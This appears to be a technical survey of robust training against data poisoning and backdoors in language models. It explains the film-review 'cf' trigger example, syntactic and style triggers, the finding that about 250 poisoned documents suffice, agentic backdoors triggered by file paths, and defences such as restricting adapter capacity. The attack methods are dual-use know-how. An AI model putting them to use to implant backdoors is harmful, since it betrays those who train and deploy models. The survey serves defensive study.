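# Robust Training Against Data Poisoning in Language Models

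## Poisoned training data, backdoors and adapters

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its behaviour comes mostly from its training examples. Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, a developer fits the model's weights (the numbers, often billions, that turn an input into an output) to an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a later user trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as sorting reviews or answering questions politely. Strangers write much of the data for both stages, so an attacker can contribute some of it.

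Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning is untargeted and makes the model worse overall. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models on partly corrupted text and found that the damage on clean text grows roughly as a power law in the corrupted share. Ordinary testing reveals this kind of damage but mostly misses backdoors. A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger, which is some feature of the input, and a behaviour the attacker chose. The model works as it should until the trigger appears. Robust training is meant to keep a model from learning a backdoor, or from retaining one it already has, without anyone first sorting the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

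### One poisoned dataset, from examples to deployment

Suppose a company wants a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. It gathers 10,000 labelled reviews, half of each kind, from a source that outsiders can edit. An attacker would like to be able to make any review come out negative. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, illustrate such an attack with the meaningless strings "cf" and "bb" as triggers. Our attacker takes 500 positive reviews, inserts "cf" somewhere in each, and changes their labels to negative. The trigger is "cf", the target label is "negative", and the poison ratio is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. (Papers do not all divide by the same number. The experiments in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poison 10% of the examples outside the target class, which with two equal classes comes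 to the same 5% of the whole.)

The company now trains its model. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the weights that the attacker is after as the minimum of a sum with two parts:

θ_P = arg min over θ of [ Σ_clean L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f(x*; θ), y_t) ]

Here f is the model with weights θ, L is the loss (a penalty for wrong answers), x* is a review with the trigger inserted, and y_t is the target label. The clean part of the sum trains the model to judge reviews, and the poisoned part trains it to answer "negative" whenever a review contains "cf". An attacker who only supplies data doesn't have to do this minimisation, because the company does it. The company's ordinary loss is a sum over all 10,000 examples and doesn't distinguish the 9,500 clean ones from the 500 poisoned ones. Models tend to learn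 the trigger quickly because it is a far simpler cue than the meaning of a review.

Before deployment, the company tests the model on 1,000 new reviews, again half positive and half negative, and it gets 930 right. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, is 93%, about what a model trained on clean data would have scored. To test the backdoor, the attacker inserts "cf" into the 500 positive test reviews and counts how many the model now calls negative. If it calls 490 of them negative, the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. The count excludes the negative reviews because "negative" is the right answer for them anyway. Cheng and colleagues call the ASR calculated this way the label flip rate.

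A model without a backdoor also makes mistakes. If it misclassifies 35 of the 500 positive reviews, its ASR is 7%. A successful defence in this example would therefore lower the ASR from 98% to about 7% and leave clean accuracy near 93%.

The changed labels can expose the attack, because a person who reads the 500 reviews will see glowing praise marked negative. In a clean-label attack, which Cheng and colleagues describe as the more insidious kind, the attacker avoids this by altering only examples that already have the target label, so checking the labels turns up nothing.

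### Four kinds of trigger

Most experiments on text use one of four triggers. The table applies each to the same invented review, "The story drags a little, but the cast is wonderful."

| Trigger | What the attacker does | The review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Inserts a string that hardly occurs in normal text | The story drags a little, but cf the cast is wonderful. |
| Fixed sentence | Adds the same innocuous phrase every time | I watched this 3D movie. The story drags a little, but the cast is wonderful. |
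| Syntax | Rewrites the text to fit one unusual sentence pattern | When the story drags, the cast is wonderful. |
| Style | Rewrites the text in a distinctive manner, such as that of the Bible | And though the tale was slow, wondrous were the players therein. |

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced the syntactic trigger in *Hidden Killer*. They objected that nearly all earlier attacks inserted extra text, which defenders could easily detect and block. In their method, a paraphrasing model rewrites each chosen example to fit a syntactic template, so no single word reveals the trigger. The usual template, given in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), is S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which describes a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The style trigger, which Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mind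 the Style of Text!*, similarly uses a style-transfer model to change a sentence's style while keeping its meaning. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, the style trigger reaches an ASR above 90% and strongly resists ONION, a defence that looks for words whose presence makes a text improbable.

These attacks were developed when models were much smaller, but researchers still test against them. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, from November 2026, uses a rare word, a fixed phrase and the same syntactic template.

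In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used any file path containing the word "anthropic" as the trigger. Such paths may already exist on machines at the targeted company, so the attacker does not need to insert the trigger once the model is in use. The backdoor fired almost equally often on paths that were in the poisoned documents and on paths that were not (92.2% and 92.0% at one stage of training), which means the model had learned the pattern rather than specific paths.

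### When the model writes text instead of choosing a label

An attacker who poisons a classifier can only make it pick the wrong label, but a poisoned text generator can produce gibberish, switch language, comply with a request it should refuse or, if it runs as an agent with terminal access, execute a command. The attacker's target is then a behaviour rather than a label, and someone has to decide what counts as an instance of that behaviour.

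Studies measure attack success in quite different ways. Cheng and colleagues describe a strict test for generators, in which the output must match or contain an answer fixed in advance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted the share of triggered texts in which a model switched from English to German. For a gibberish backdoor, they gave no percentage and instead measured the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Hu and colleagues had their agent answer each prompt 32 times and counted a success if it issued the malicious command even once, reasoning that a real attacker gets many attempts.

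A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) can depend on what counts as success. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer triggered harmful requests with the single word "Sure" and then stop. The ASR was about zero when measured by harmful content, but close to 100% when measured by how often "Sure" appeared.

Clean accuracy also needs adapting. For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues defined it as the share of texts without the trigger in which the model did not switch languages. They added near-trigger accuracy, the same measurement on inputs containing a string that only resembles the trigger.

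### Three places where the poison can sit

**Clean base model, poisoned fine-tuning data.** The film-review company is in this situation. The defender controls the whole fine-tuning run: which weights to train, the loss, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and any changes to the data itself. But the defender doesn't know which examples the attacker poisoned. Most methods for robust training assume this situation, and it gives them the most options because the backdoor does not exist until training creates it.

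**Poisoned base model, clean fine-tuning data.** In weight poisoning, the defender downloads a model whose weights already contain a backdoor. The defender controls the fine-tuning data and procedure but not the initial weights. The attacker typically knows the architecture and the likely task, and uses substitute data to build a backdoor meant to survive later fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues describe one such attack, which adds a penalty during poisoning wherever the backdoor's gradient and the gradient of later fine-tuning would point in opposite directions.

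Users often download adapters, which are small add-on modules, from public repositories such as Hugging Face. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a malicious adapter compromised an otherwise sound model. The defender may never see the data an adapter was trained on, and can then only decide whether to attach it and whether to train or alter it further before use.

If an attacker's web pages enter a pretraining corpus, the developer trains on poisoned data, and everyone who later fine-tunes the released model starts with a poisoned model. Ordinary training does not necessarily remove the poison's effects. In the strongest attack that Hu and colleagues ran, the attack success rate was 92.0% after the first round of clean post-training and 92.7% after the last.

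### Full fine-tuning, adapters and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. The alternative is to freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. *Adapters* (2023) formalises this as finding the new parameters Φ that minimise the loss on the dataset while the original parameters Θ stay frozen. An adapter is any small trainable module added in this way, and three designs are relevant to what follows.

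Bottleneck adapters are the oldest of these methods. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu et al., 2019) inserted two small modules into every layer of BERT, an early language model. Each module reduces a vector of d numbers to m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d, and adds it to the original vector. The module's projections start near zero, so it initially passes its input through almost unchanged, and training begins from the original network's behaviour. Each module has 2md + d + m parameters. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, adapters scored 80.0 on average against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task.

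Prefix-tuning leaves the model's layers unchanged and adds context. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) placed a short run of trainable vectors in front of the input at every layer, which the model can attend to as if they were words. With vectors amounting to about 0.1% of the model's parameters, the method matched full fine-tuning at turning tables into text but scored somewhat lower at summarising news articles (35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary).

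LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weight matrices themselves, but only in a restricted way. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and learned a correction to it:

W′ = W + sBA, with s = α/r

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when r changes. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The rank limits the correction because A reduces x to r numbers, and B builds the whole correction from them. With r = 1, every input gets the same correction vector, scaled by a number that depends on the input.

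LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example width and 8 as an example rank. Full fine-tuning of one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 16,777,216 parameters. LoRA at rank 8 trains r(d + k) = 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.39% of that. At rank 1, it would train 8,192. A bottleneck adapter with m = 64 on vectors of the same width has 528,448 parameters.

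The LoRA paper found that a rank of one or two was enough for some tasks on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Using rank 4 on two matrices per attention layer cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the user can add the adapter's update, sBA, to the original weights, W. The adapted model then runs as fast as the original, but the adapter is no longer a separate object. If someone merges a poisoned adapter this way and republishes the result, the next user gets a poisoned base model.

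If so few parameters are enough to learn a useful task, they may well be enough to learn a backdoor, and Liu and colleagues do count backdoors as a severe threat under LoRA. Several defences rest on the hope that this restriction hurts the backdoor more than the task, but that needs evidence.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Larger datasets are not necessarily safer from poisoning, although researchers' long-standing practice of describing attacks by their poison ratio suggests they are. The main evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the amount usually considered optimal for a given computing budget. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents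 into each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the trained model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the team had the models continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of 50 with the trigger as a successful attack.

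The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. Training on more than twenty times as much clean text did not protect the larger model.

The pattern held in other settings. The team resumed pretraining Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that switches the output to German, and varied the poison ratio from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples seen. Packing many of them into one batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the link between the trigger and the German output. In fine-tuning, the team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with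 harmful requests followed by a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the ASR.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant across dataset sizes, but it varies with the behaviour being implanted. *The 'Sure' Trap* puts the threshold for its fine-tuning attack at around 50 examples. *SilentCall* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden tool calls, found no successful backdoor in any run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

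It is even harder for a backdoor to survive later training. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through post-training. Hu and colleagues put 2,500 poisoned documents with a rare-string trigger in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. After post-training, their 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. Their 92.7% result required the file-path trigger and poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, about half a million documents. Anthropic's account of the 2025 experiments leaves open whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Despite these limits, relying on clean data to dilute the poison still looks like a poor plan.

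### Why not just find the poison?

The three obvious alternatives to robust training are all forms of detection. A defender can filter suspicious examples out of the training data, refuse inputs after deployment that seem to contain a trigger, or scan a finished model for signs of a backdoor. The errors of these methods are misses and false alarms. Robust training does not judge whether a given example is poisoned or a given model has a backdoor. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction. In their account, a defence tries to neutralise the backdoor whether or not anyone establishes that there is one, so the relevant measures are attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy.

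Detection works best when the trigger looks odd, like the string "cf" in the middle of a review. A sentence that begins with "when" looks ordinary, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also remove a lot of harmless text. The documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues were similarly inconspicuous. They stated the link between trigger and command in plain text, for instance in a note describing a routine software fix, and scored 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations that demonstrated the attack.

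Filtering is even harder because an attack needs so few poisoned documents. If 250 are enough and a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker only needs to post 2,500.

Robust training is not always the best defence. Hu and colleagues themselves favour checking an agent's commands before they run, since the attack must end in a command whatever the trigger was. That is sensible for agents, but it does little for the film-review company, whose model only outputs labels, because the attack succeeds as soon as the model outputs the wrong one.

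## How a model learns the task and the backdoor at different speeds

The film-review company cannot tell which reviews the attacker altered, but it controls how its model learns from them. That control helps only if the model learns "cf means negative" differently from how it learns to tell good reviews from bad ones. Most robust training methods assume that the model learns one before the other. Researchers who measured the order got opposite results, and there are defences based on each.

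### Evidence that the model learns the task first

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) divides fine-tuning on poisoned data into two stages. In the moderate-fitting stage, the model mainly learns the real task, which is what most of the examples have in common. In the overfitting stage, it also learns the trigger. The idea came from research on mislabelled data, where a pre-trained model learns the general pattern, stops improving for a while, and then quickly memorises the wrong labels.

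To observe the stages, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model about the size of BERT. The training data was SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with rare-word triggers such as "cf" in some of the sentences. They trained a modified LoRA in which one small network generates all of the adapter's weights from a short list of numbers. The length of that list, called the bottleneck dimension, limits the whole adapter at once, whereas LoRA's rank limits each matrix separately.

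They measured clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) at regular intervals during training. With a bottleneck dimension of 256, both ended high, but clean accuracy rose earlier. With a dimension of 1, clean accuracy fluctuated for a while before rising, and ASR stayed low throughout training. In a related run at dimension 1 with a 5% poison ratio, final clean accuracy was 92.64% and ASR was 10.96%.

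Zhu and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of the reviews. Early in the run at dimension 256, negative reviews with a trigger lay almost on top of negative reviews without one, so the trigger made hardly any difference. By the end, the triggered reviews had split off into four clusters, one for each trigger word.

In another experiment, which involved no attack, they trained one model on a mixture of the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 and 464 news items from AG News, a topic-sorting task. When they cut the bottleneck dimension from 32 to 1, accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 94.56% to 92.20%, but accuracy on the news items fell from 95.42% to 71.21%. Training for one epoch (one pass over the data) instead of ten also hurt the news task much more. The news items were about 6% of the mixture, so a model may learn a trigger late simply because few examples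 contain it.

### Evidence that the model learns the trigger first

A year earlier, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) reported the reverse for images in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and poisoned 10% of the data with each of nine attacks in turn. Under every attack, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell even faster with stronger attacks and higher poison ratios.

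Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this. A trigger that is hard to learn either works less often or needs more poisoned examples, which make the attack easier to notice.

Their defence exploits the gap. In the early epochs it replaces each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5

so that training pushes the loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. Clean examples hover around that threshold, while poisoned examples fall fast enough to slip past it. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, the model minimises the loss on everything else and maximises it on that 1%, which should break the link between trigger and target label. The method does sort out a few suspects, but it leaves most of the poison in the training data.

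Gu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, also found that a backdoor was learned faster than the task in a pre-trained language model. They were designing an attack that would make backdoors in adapters survive a user's later training. They froze BERT and trained only the adapters on SST-2, with five rare words as triggers. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster than the loss on clean examples, and to a lower level, whether the adapters were placed after BERT's layers or alongside them. The gradients from clean and poisoned examples also pointed in conflicting directions, so an update that helped with one tended to work against the other.

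*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that a model rarely forgets a poisoned example once it has memorised it. Any safe period in training therefore comes before the model learns the backdoor, and the defender can't return to it by training for longer.

### What the lower layers already reveal

Both findings treat the model as a single learner. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, studied the model's layers separately. They froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier (a probe) on the output of one layer at a time. Each probe had one transformer layer and a final layer that chose the label. Because RoBERTa's weights stayed fixed, a probe could succeed only if the information it needed was already present in that layer's output.

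The training data was SST-2 with a 5% poison ratio. One version used the word "bb" as the trigger and another used Biblical style. The probes on layers 0 to 4 reached a very low loss on poisoned validation examples, while their loss on clean examples stayed high. The probes on layers 1 and 4 had already fitted the poisoned training examples after 300 steps. In a plot of the layer-1 probe's representations, poisoned reviews were well separated from clean ones, but positive and negative reviews were mixed together.

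This fits earlier research, which found that the lower layers of such models mostly carry information about words, phrases and syntax, while higher layers represent meaning. The lower layers can detect a word trigger and, apparently, an archaic style, but the model needs the upper layers to tell whether a review is favourable. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Its lower layers were enough to recognise a white square or a black line, but not the objects in CIFAR-10.

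### What "frequency" means for a mapping

*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical reason why a model learns the trigger first. "Frequency" here means how abruptly a model's output changes between similar inputs, not how often a word occurs. On a weather map, the gradual warming from north to south is a low-frequency pattern, and the differences between one street and the next are high-frequency. Sentiment has many high-frequency patterns. For example, "The cast is wonderful" and "The cast is hardly wonderful" are similar inputs that need opposite labels.

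To separate the two parts, Wu and colleagues smooth the outputs. Let e_i be the embedding of input i (the list of numbers that represents its words) and y_i the model's output for it. The low-frequency part is a weighted average of the outputs for all inputs in the set, in which nearby inputs count most:

y_i(low) = Σ_j G_ij y_j / Σ_j G_ij, where G_ij = exp(−‖e_i − e_j‖² / 2δ)

The high-frequency part is the remainder, y_i − y_i(low). The constant δ, set to 4, determines how far the averaging reaches. Dividing the size of each part by the size of the whole output gives a low-frequency ratio and a high-frequency ratio. For example, if the output is a single score, and a review scores 1 while the weighted average around it is 0.6, its low-frequency ratio is 0.6 and its high-frequency ratio is 0.4.

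In experiments that trained BERT on SST-2 with word triggers and with a fixed-sentence trigger, the low-frequency ratio on triggered inputs stayed near 1.0 throughout training. The high-frequency ratio on those inputs was typically about a hundredth of its value on clean inputs, where it rose gradually as the model learned. Neural networks tend to fit low frequencies before high ones (the frequency principle), so if the backdoor is almost all low frequency, the model should learn it sooner than the task.

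These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. All the triggered inputs have the same target label, so once the model gives them all the same output, every output equals the average of its neighbours and the high-frequency part is zero, whatever the trigger is. A set of clean reviews that were all negative would probably score much the same. A backdoor is defined by an abrupt change, in which the same review gets opposite answers with and without "cf", and a calculation over triggered inputs alone leaves that change out. The analysis therefore supports the claim that a constant answer is easy to fit, but the layer probes are better evidence that a trigger is easy to notice.

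### Can both orders be right?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, any of which might explain the disagreement.

| Experiment | Starting model | Part trained | Measurement | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Untrained image classifier | Whole model | Loss on training examples | Trigger |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pre-trained RoBERTa | Modified LoRA | Clean accuracy and ASR | Task |
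| Gu and colleagues | Pre-trained BERT | Adapters | Loss on training examples | Trigger |
| Tang and colleagues | Pre-trained RoBERTa | Probe on a low layer | Loss on training and validation examples | Trigger |
| Wu and colleagues | Pre-trained BERT | Whole model | Error relative to the labels | Trigger |

Zhu and colleagues noticed that their results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, and suggested that pre-training explains the difference. On their account, a pre-trained model already has features suited to the real task and has little left to learn, while a model trained from scratch has to build those features and so finds the trigger easier to learn than the task. They checked this on an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet. With a small patch as the trigger and a low learning rate, clean accuracy was high and the attack success rate low for the first few epochs. Tang and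 colleagues agree, and think that it is mainly image models trained from scratch that learn the trigger before the task. Pre-training probably does explain the results of Li and colleagues, but it can't explain those of Gu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, who both started from a pre-trained BERT.

A low learning rate could keep a model in the first stage for longer, and Zhu and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues didn't use one. But the language experiments don't fit this explanation. Gu and Wu and their colleagues trained BERT at 0.00002 and found that it learned the trigger faster than the task. Zhu and colleagues trained their modified LoRA at 0.0003, fifteen times higher, and found that it learned the task faster. Rates for different kinds of module aren't strictly comparable, but if a low rate explained these results, Zhu and colleagues' rate should have been the lower one.

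The choice of layers explains how Tang and colleagues could find that their probes learned the trigger before the task and still believe that RoBERTa as a whole learns the task first. A probe on layer 1 has no access to the upper layers, which hold the sentiment information. The choice of layers doesn't distinguish Zhu and colleagues from Gu and colleagues, because both groups froze the base model and trained small modules inside it.

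Gu and colleagues inserted triggers into 50% of the samples, ten times the share that Tang and colleagues used. At 5%, a model sees about 480 poisoned examples in 300 steps of 32 examples each. At 50%, it would see that many in 30 steps, perhaps before it had made much progress on sentiment. The attacks on larger models depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share, so a high poison ratio may let the model reach the required number in fewer steps. But Wu and colleagues used 10% by default, so the ratio is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

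The most promising explanation for the disagreement is that the two camps measured different things. Accuracy and attack success rate show when a model starts to behave in a certain way, while a loss curve mostly shows when it finishes learning.

Suppose that after 200 steps a model classifies 90% of clean reviews correctly but does not yet respond to the trigger "cf". It gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.1 on a glowing review containing the trigger, for a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. By step 600 it has learned the trigger and gives that label a probability of 0.99, so the loss is 0.01. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on 92% of clean reviews and 0.2 on the remaining 8%, which are hard, the clean loss is still about 0.18. The model learned the task first, but the poisoned loss falls more steeply than the clean loss and ends far lower.

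Roughly speaking, the low-frequency error in Wu and colleagues' curves fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly on triggered inputs, while it declined gradually on clean inputs.

Tang and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They applied the method of Li and colleagues to RoBERTa and measured what share of the 1% of examples with the lowest loss was poisoned. The share was 2.1% to 5.5% after one epoch, depending on the threshold γ, and 13.5% to 15.6% after ten. If the poison ratio was 5%, as in their other experiments, poisoned examples were no more common than chance among the best-fitted examples at first, and about three times as common as chance later. We would expect this if the model starts learning the trigger late but then fits poisoned examples better than clean ones. However, the method's altered loss interferes with ordinary training, so an ordinary run that recorded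 clean and poisoned loss, clean accuracy and ASR at every step would be more convincing.

The same figures show that a low average loss is a poor guide to which individual examples are poisoned. Even after ten epochs, more than 84% of the suspected examples were clean, presumably because an easy clean review can have as low a loss as a poisoned one.

Whether the model learns the task or the backdoor first also depends on the trigger. For the syntactic trigger on AG News, Zhu and colleagues found that training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate barely reduced the ASR. They suggest that the paraphrasing changes news text so much that the model learns the trigger early. Likewise, their pre-trained image classifier had no useful safe period when the attacker blended a pattern into the whole picture instead of adding a small patch. Wu and colleagues expect the opposite for style triggers,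 which also alter the whole text, because they consider these triggers subtle and therefore harder to learn. Neither explanation has been tested on its own.

### Which defences depend on which observation

Zhu and colleagues' defense requires the model to learn the task before the backdoor, since it restricts the model's capacity, the number of epochs or the learning rate so that training never reaches the stage where the model learns the backdoor. Li and colleagues' method requires the loss on poisoned examples to fall first. When Tang and colleagues tried Li's method on RoBERTa, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 67% and 91%, which is unsurprising given how few of the examples flagged as suspect were poisoned.

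Tang and colleagues propose adding a classifier to a low layer to absorb the backdoor. The dispute affects this defence less, because it requires only that a low layer reveal the trigger more readily than the task. Wu and colleagues accept that the backdoor has a head start and rescale part of a LoRA adapter to help the clean task catch up. They also steer updates towards the gradient of a few trusted examples, which relies on the conflict between gradients that Gu and colleagues observed.

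An attacker may be able to change how quickly the model learns the backdoor. Wang, Ding and colleagues, in *Training with More Confidence*, call the difference in learning behaviour a weak observation and note that an adaptive attack with slow poisoning can get past defences that use it. Li and colleagues would answer that slow triggers make weak attacks, and two of the slowest in their experiments did have a less abrupt fall in loss. Still, an attacker only needs the model to learn the trigger by the end of training. If the defender stops training early, the attacker would instead prefer a trigger that the model learns quickly. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the syntactic poison ratio from 10% to 20%, the attack success rate at bottleneck dimension 1 rose from 42.11% to 65.90%.

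Nearly all of these measurements come from classifiers built on models of BERT's size. Wu and colleagues repeated their Fourier analysis on the larger Llama-2-7B. Their rescaled adapter, used without the trusted examples, delayed the backdoor early in training, but the model then learned it rapidly, which they attributed to the model's spare capacity. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on larger models measured how many poisoned examples an attack needs, but not whether the model learned the task or the trigger first. Any defence for text generators and agents that relies on this order is therefore based on extrapolation from small classifiers.

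## Limiting what fine-tuning can fit: low rank, few epochs, low learning rate

If a model learns to judge reviews before it learns what "cf" means, the film-review company could try to limit training so that the model learns only the first. Zhu and colleagues proposed three ways to do this: an adapter with less capacity, fewer passes over the data, and a lower learning rate. These defences are very easy to try because the company would only have to change a few settings. It would not need to inspect any examples, guess the trigger or have any trusted data.

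These limits assume that a model can learn the task with less change than it needs to learn the backdoor. Earlier research had found that most language tasks have a small intrinsic dimension, meaning that fine-tuning has to adjust only a few independent quantities in a pre-trained model for it to do them well. If learning the trigger requires adjusting a few more, a tight enough limit might prevent it.

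### Generating a whole adapter from one small vector

Ordinary adapters turned out not to be tight enough. Zhu and colleagues report that standard LoRA and standard bottleneck adapters gave little protection under normal settings, and they blame the place where the limits sit. Bottleneck adapters and prefixes put no low-rank limit on their updates, and LoRA's separate limits on dozens of matrices still let the changes combine in many ways. The modified LoRA from their learning-speed experiments is one case of their remedy, which works as follows:

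1. Choose an adapter design, which defines N trainable matrices and bias vectors, W₁ to W_N.
2. Flatten each of them into a list. A matrix with 768 rows and 8 columns becomes a list of 6,144 numbers.
3. Join the lists into one long vector, V_all.
4. Instead of training V_all directly, generate it with a small network: V_all = Proj₂(σ(Proj₁(E))). E is a trainable vector, Proj₁ reduces it to d_I numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, and Proj₂ expands the result to the full length of V_all.
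5. Cut V_all back into matrices, put them in the adapter, run the model and use the loss to update E, Proj₁ and Proj₂. The base model stays frozen.

The number d_I is the bottleneck dimension. For example, a LoRA of rank 8 on two matrices in each of RoBERTa's 12 layers has 294,912 weights. With d_I = 1, the generator computes all of them from a single number.

Strictly speaking, a small d_I doesn't restrict which adapters training can reach. E is the same for every input, so the generator only has to produce one vector. Proj₂ is trainable and has at least one weight for every entry in V_all. At d_I = 1, the output is a number a multiplied by a list of 294,912 trainable weights, and training can turn that product into any adapter as long as a isn't zero. The generator also has more trainable parameters than the adapter it replaces, with about 9.4 million in Proj₂ alone at d_I = 32.

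The bottleneck does affect how fast the adapter changes. Each entry in V_all is a sum of d_I products, a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …, where the p's are weights in Proj₂. Adam, the usual optimiser for such models, shifts every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so an entry in V_all shifts by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the absolute values of the a's. If the a's are of similar size, cutting the bottleneck from 32 to 4 makes these shifts about eight times smaller. The capacity control may therefore work mainly by lowering the effective learning rate. Freezing Proj₂ at random values would make d_I limit the adapter's capacity and show how much of the protection comes from that limit, but Zhu and colleagues always trained Proj₂.

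### Results by type of trigger

Whatever the mechanism, reducing d_I worked very well in the main experiment, which used RoBERTa, the SST-2 film reviews and rare-word triggers. With a bottleneck adapter generated this way, reducing d_I from 32 to 4 cut the ASR from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. The remaining ASR is not far above the model's error rate on clean reviews. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with generated LoRA or prefix weights, and on AG News and a hate-speech dataset.

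Keeping the model from learning other triggers was much harder. The table shows results on SST-2 for a fixed-sentence trigger and a Biblical-style trigger. The capacity rows use generated LoRA, and the other rows use full fine-tuning.

| Control | Setting | Sentence: ASR | Sentence: clean accuracy | Style: ASR | Style: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck dimension | 32 | 100.00% | 94.56% | 85.96% | 94.67% |
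| | 4 | 98.36% | 93.96% | 61.51% | 94.01% |
| | 1 | 42.21% | 92.81% | 60.86% | 91.43% |
| Epochs | 10 | 99.89% | 94.89% | 86.18% | 94.23% |
| | 2 | 86.95% | 93.03% | 72.15% | 94.01% |
| | 1 | 35.20% | 90.77% | 61.84% | 93.79% |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 100.00% | 94.78% | 86.18% | 94.23% |
| | 0.000001 | 94.08% | 93.03% | 61.18% | 93.30% |
| | 0.0000005 | 60.75% | 91.60% | 42.21% | 91.76% |

A bottleneck of 4 nearly eliminated the word triggers but left the sentence trigger at 98.36%. Training for a single epoch brought the sentence trigger to its lowest figure, 35.20%, but lowered accuracy by about four points. The syntactic trigger still reached 42.11% at a bottleneck of 1. Some of what remains may be ordinary error, because rewriting a review in Biblical style can blur its sentiment, and the table doesn't include a model trained on clean data for comparison.

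A fixed sentence survived a tight limit better than a handful of rare words did, which is odd if the limit simply shuts out complicated triggers. The sentence may have survived better because every poisoned example in that attack repeated it, whereas the word attack used four trigger words, each of which appeared in only some of the poisoned examples.

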